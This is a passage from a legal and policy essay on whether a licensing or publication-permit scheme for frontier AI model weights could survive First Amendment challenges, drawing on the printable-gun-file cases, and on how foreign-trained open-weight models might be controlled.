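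The digital-rights group EFF, which supported the encryption challenges, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. It criticised the June export controls because officials had imposed them on one company without clear standards. EFF accepts that real security risks may justify limited regulation. Its argument also covers people who use models to express themselves. Mark and Scher partly agree, since they think the First Amendment probably protects text produced with a model as the user's own speech. Customers could therefore challenge an order that closed a hosted model even if the weights had no protection.

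American courts distrust prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before speaking. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a release permit for AI models if it comes with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and it required the censor to start the court case and prove it. Anthropic's draft would meet that last requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify an order, but the developer would have to start the case. Later rulings have been more lenient about licences that do not depend on what the applicant wants to say, so the Act might well survive.

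Secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher think courts would allow the government to forbid publication of a scientific paper only if the paper threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licensing scheme would be much easier to defend if it controlled the release of models but not papers about them.

Officials also cannot lawfully use their powers to punish a company for its opinions, whatever the legal status of model weights. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. EFF reports that a court temporarily blocked the sanctions that followed. Written criteria for licences and permits would protect companies against this kind of retaliation, and would protect honest officials by letting them show why they refused an application.

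The other requirement is a clear law. American courts expect Congress to authorise a major new power explicitly, and *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that existing laws could not support a full licensing system. Mark and Scher worry that, even with a new law, agencies make rules too slowly for AI. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the first thresholds into the law.

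### The cases on printable gun files

Lawsuits over printable guns test these arguments on files that are plainly dangerous and easy to copy. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted designs for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department told the company to remove them because posting them online might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. The company sued, arguing that the files were speech.

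In 2016 a federal appeals court voted two to one to keep the restriction in place while the case continued. The majority compared what each side stood to lose, without deciding whether the files were speech. If the company eventually won, it would have suffered only a delay, but if it posted the files and then lost, they would stay online permanently. The same reasoning would support temporarily halting the publication of model weights, whether or not weights are speech.

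The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the permission. The government then moved most civilian guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, with the special rule for ready-to-print files. In 2021 another appeals court let the move go ahead because Congress had barred judges from reviewing it. That court did not settle the speech question either.

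A 2018 New Jersey law instead makes it a crime to distribute printable gun files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. An AI law could copy this by allowing developers to share restricted weights only with licensed recipients. Defense Distributed challenged the New Jersey law and lost in a federal appeals court early in 2026. The judges ruled that whether the First Amendment covers a particular file depends on what the file does and how people use it, and declined to treat all computer code as speech. The company had not said enough in its complaint about the files' function or use.

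This ruling gives Mark and Scher's view of weights some support. A person can open a gun design on a screen and study how the parts fit together, which is hard to do with a list of trillions of numbers. Judges who will not assume that a gun file is speech are therefore unlikely to assume that weights are. But a publisher with better evidence, such as the university laboratory, might still persuade a court that its weights are speech, and the ruling binds only the federal courts in one region. The Supreme Court has not decided whether gun files or weights are speech.

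A legislature should therefore write a publication permit that could survive a legal challenge even if courts decide that model weights are partly speech. The permit should depend on a model's tested capabilities, and never on the opinions in its output. It should also cover only the most capable models, because a rule that covered every student's project would be much harder to defend.

### Models trained and published abroad

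The scheme does not bind a foreign company that trains a model in its own country and publishes the weights, and an American court cannot easily fine the company or jail its managers. A foreign gun has to cross a border, where a customs officer can ask for papers, but a person in Ohio can download a model from a foreign server without any official seeing it arrive.

Control over chips is the strongest tool before a model exists. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access to Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot would still release models, but after a long delay. Chip controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which an American register would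 not cover.

After a model is published, a government can act against companies within its reach. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the Commission can fine them. This gives the Commission influence over a developer with European customers, but very little over one that posts a model file online and sells nothing in the EU.

The United States could also regulate the companies that distribute a foreign model. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still allowed the law. A similar law could stop American cloud companies and download sites from offering a listed foreign model. But the Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data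 through the app. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine sends no data to the developer, so the government would need to prove a different danger.

Such a ban would also deprive law-abiding companies of a cheap model, while a criminal group could still get the file from a foreign site or by torrent. If the concern is hacking, officials would do more good by requiring cloud companies to watch for attacks launched from their own chips and by helping likely targets fix their weaknesses. A ban makes more sense when the model is unsafe for honest users, for example because researchers have found a hidden fault in it.

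To prevent publication abroad, governments would have to agree on rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that cloud companies could serve only certified developers from countries that had joined a common system. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could start such a system on their own. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, but it would be the hardest member to recruit because it regards American chip controls as an attack on its industry. Any agreement would have to cover the first release of a model's weights, because neither American nor Chinese export rules restrict who can download weights that are already public.
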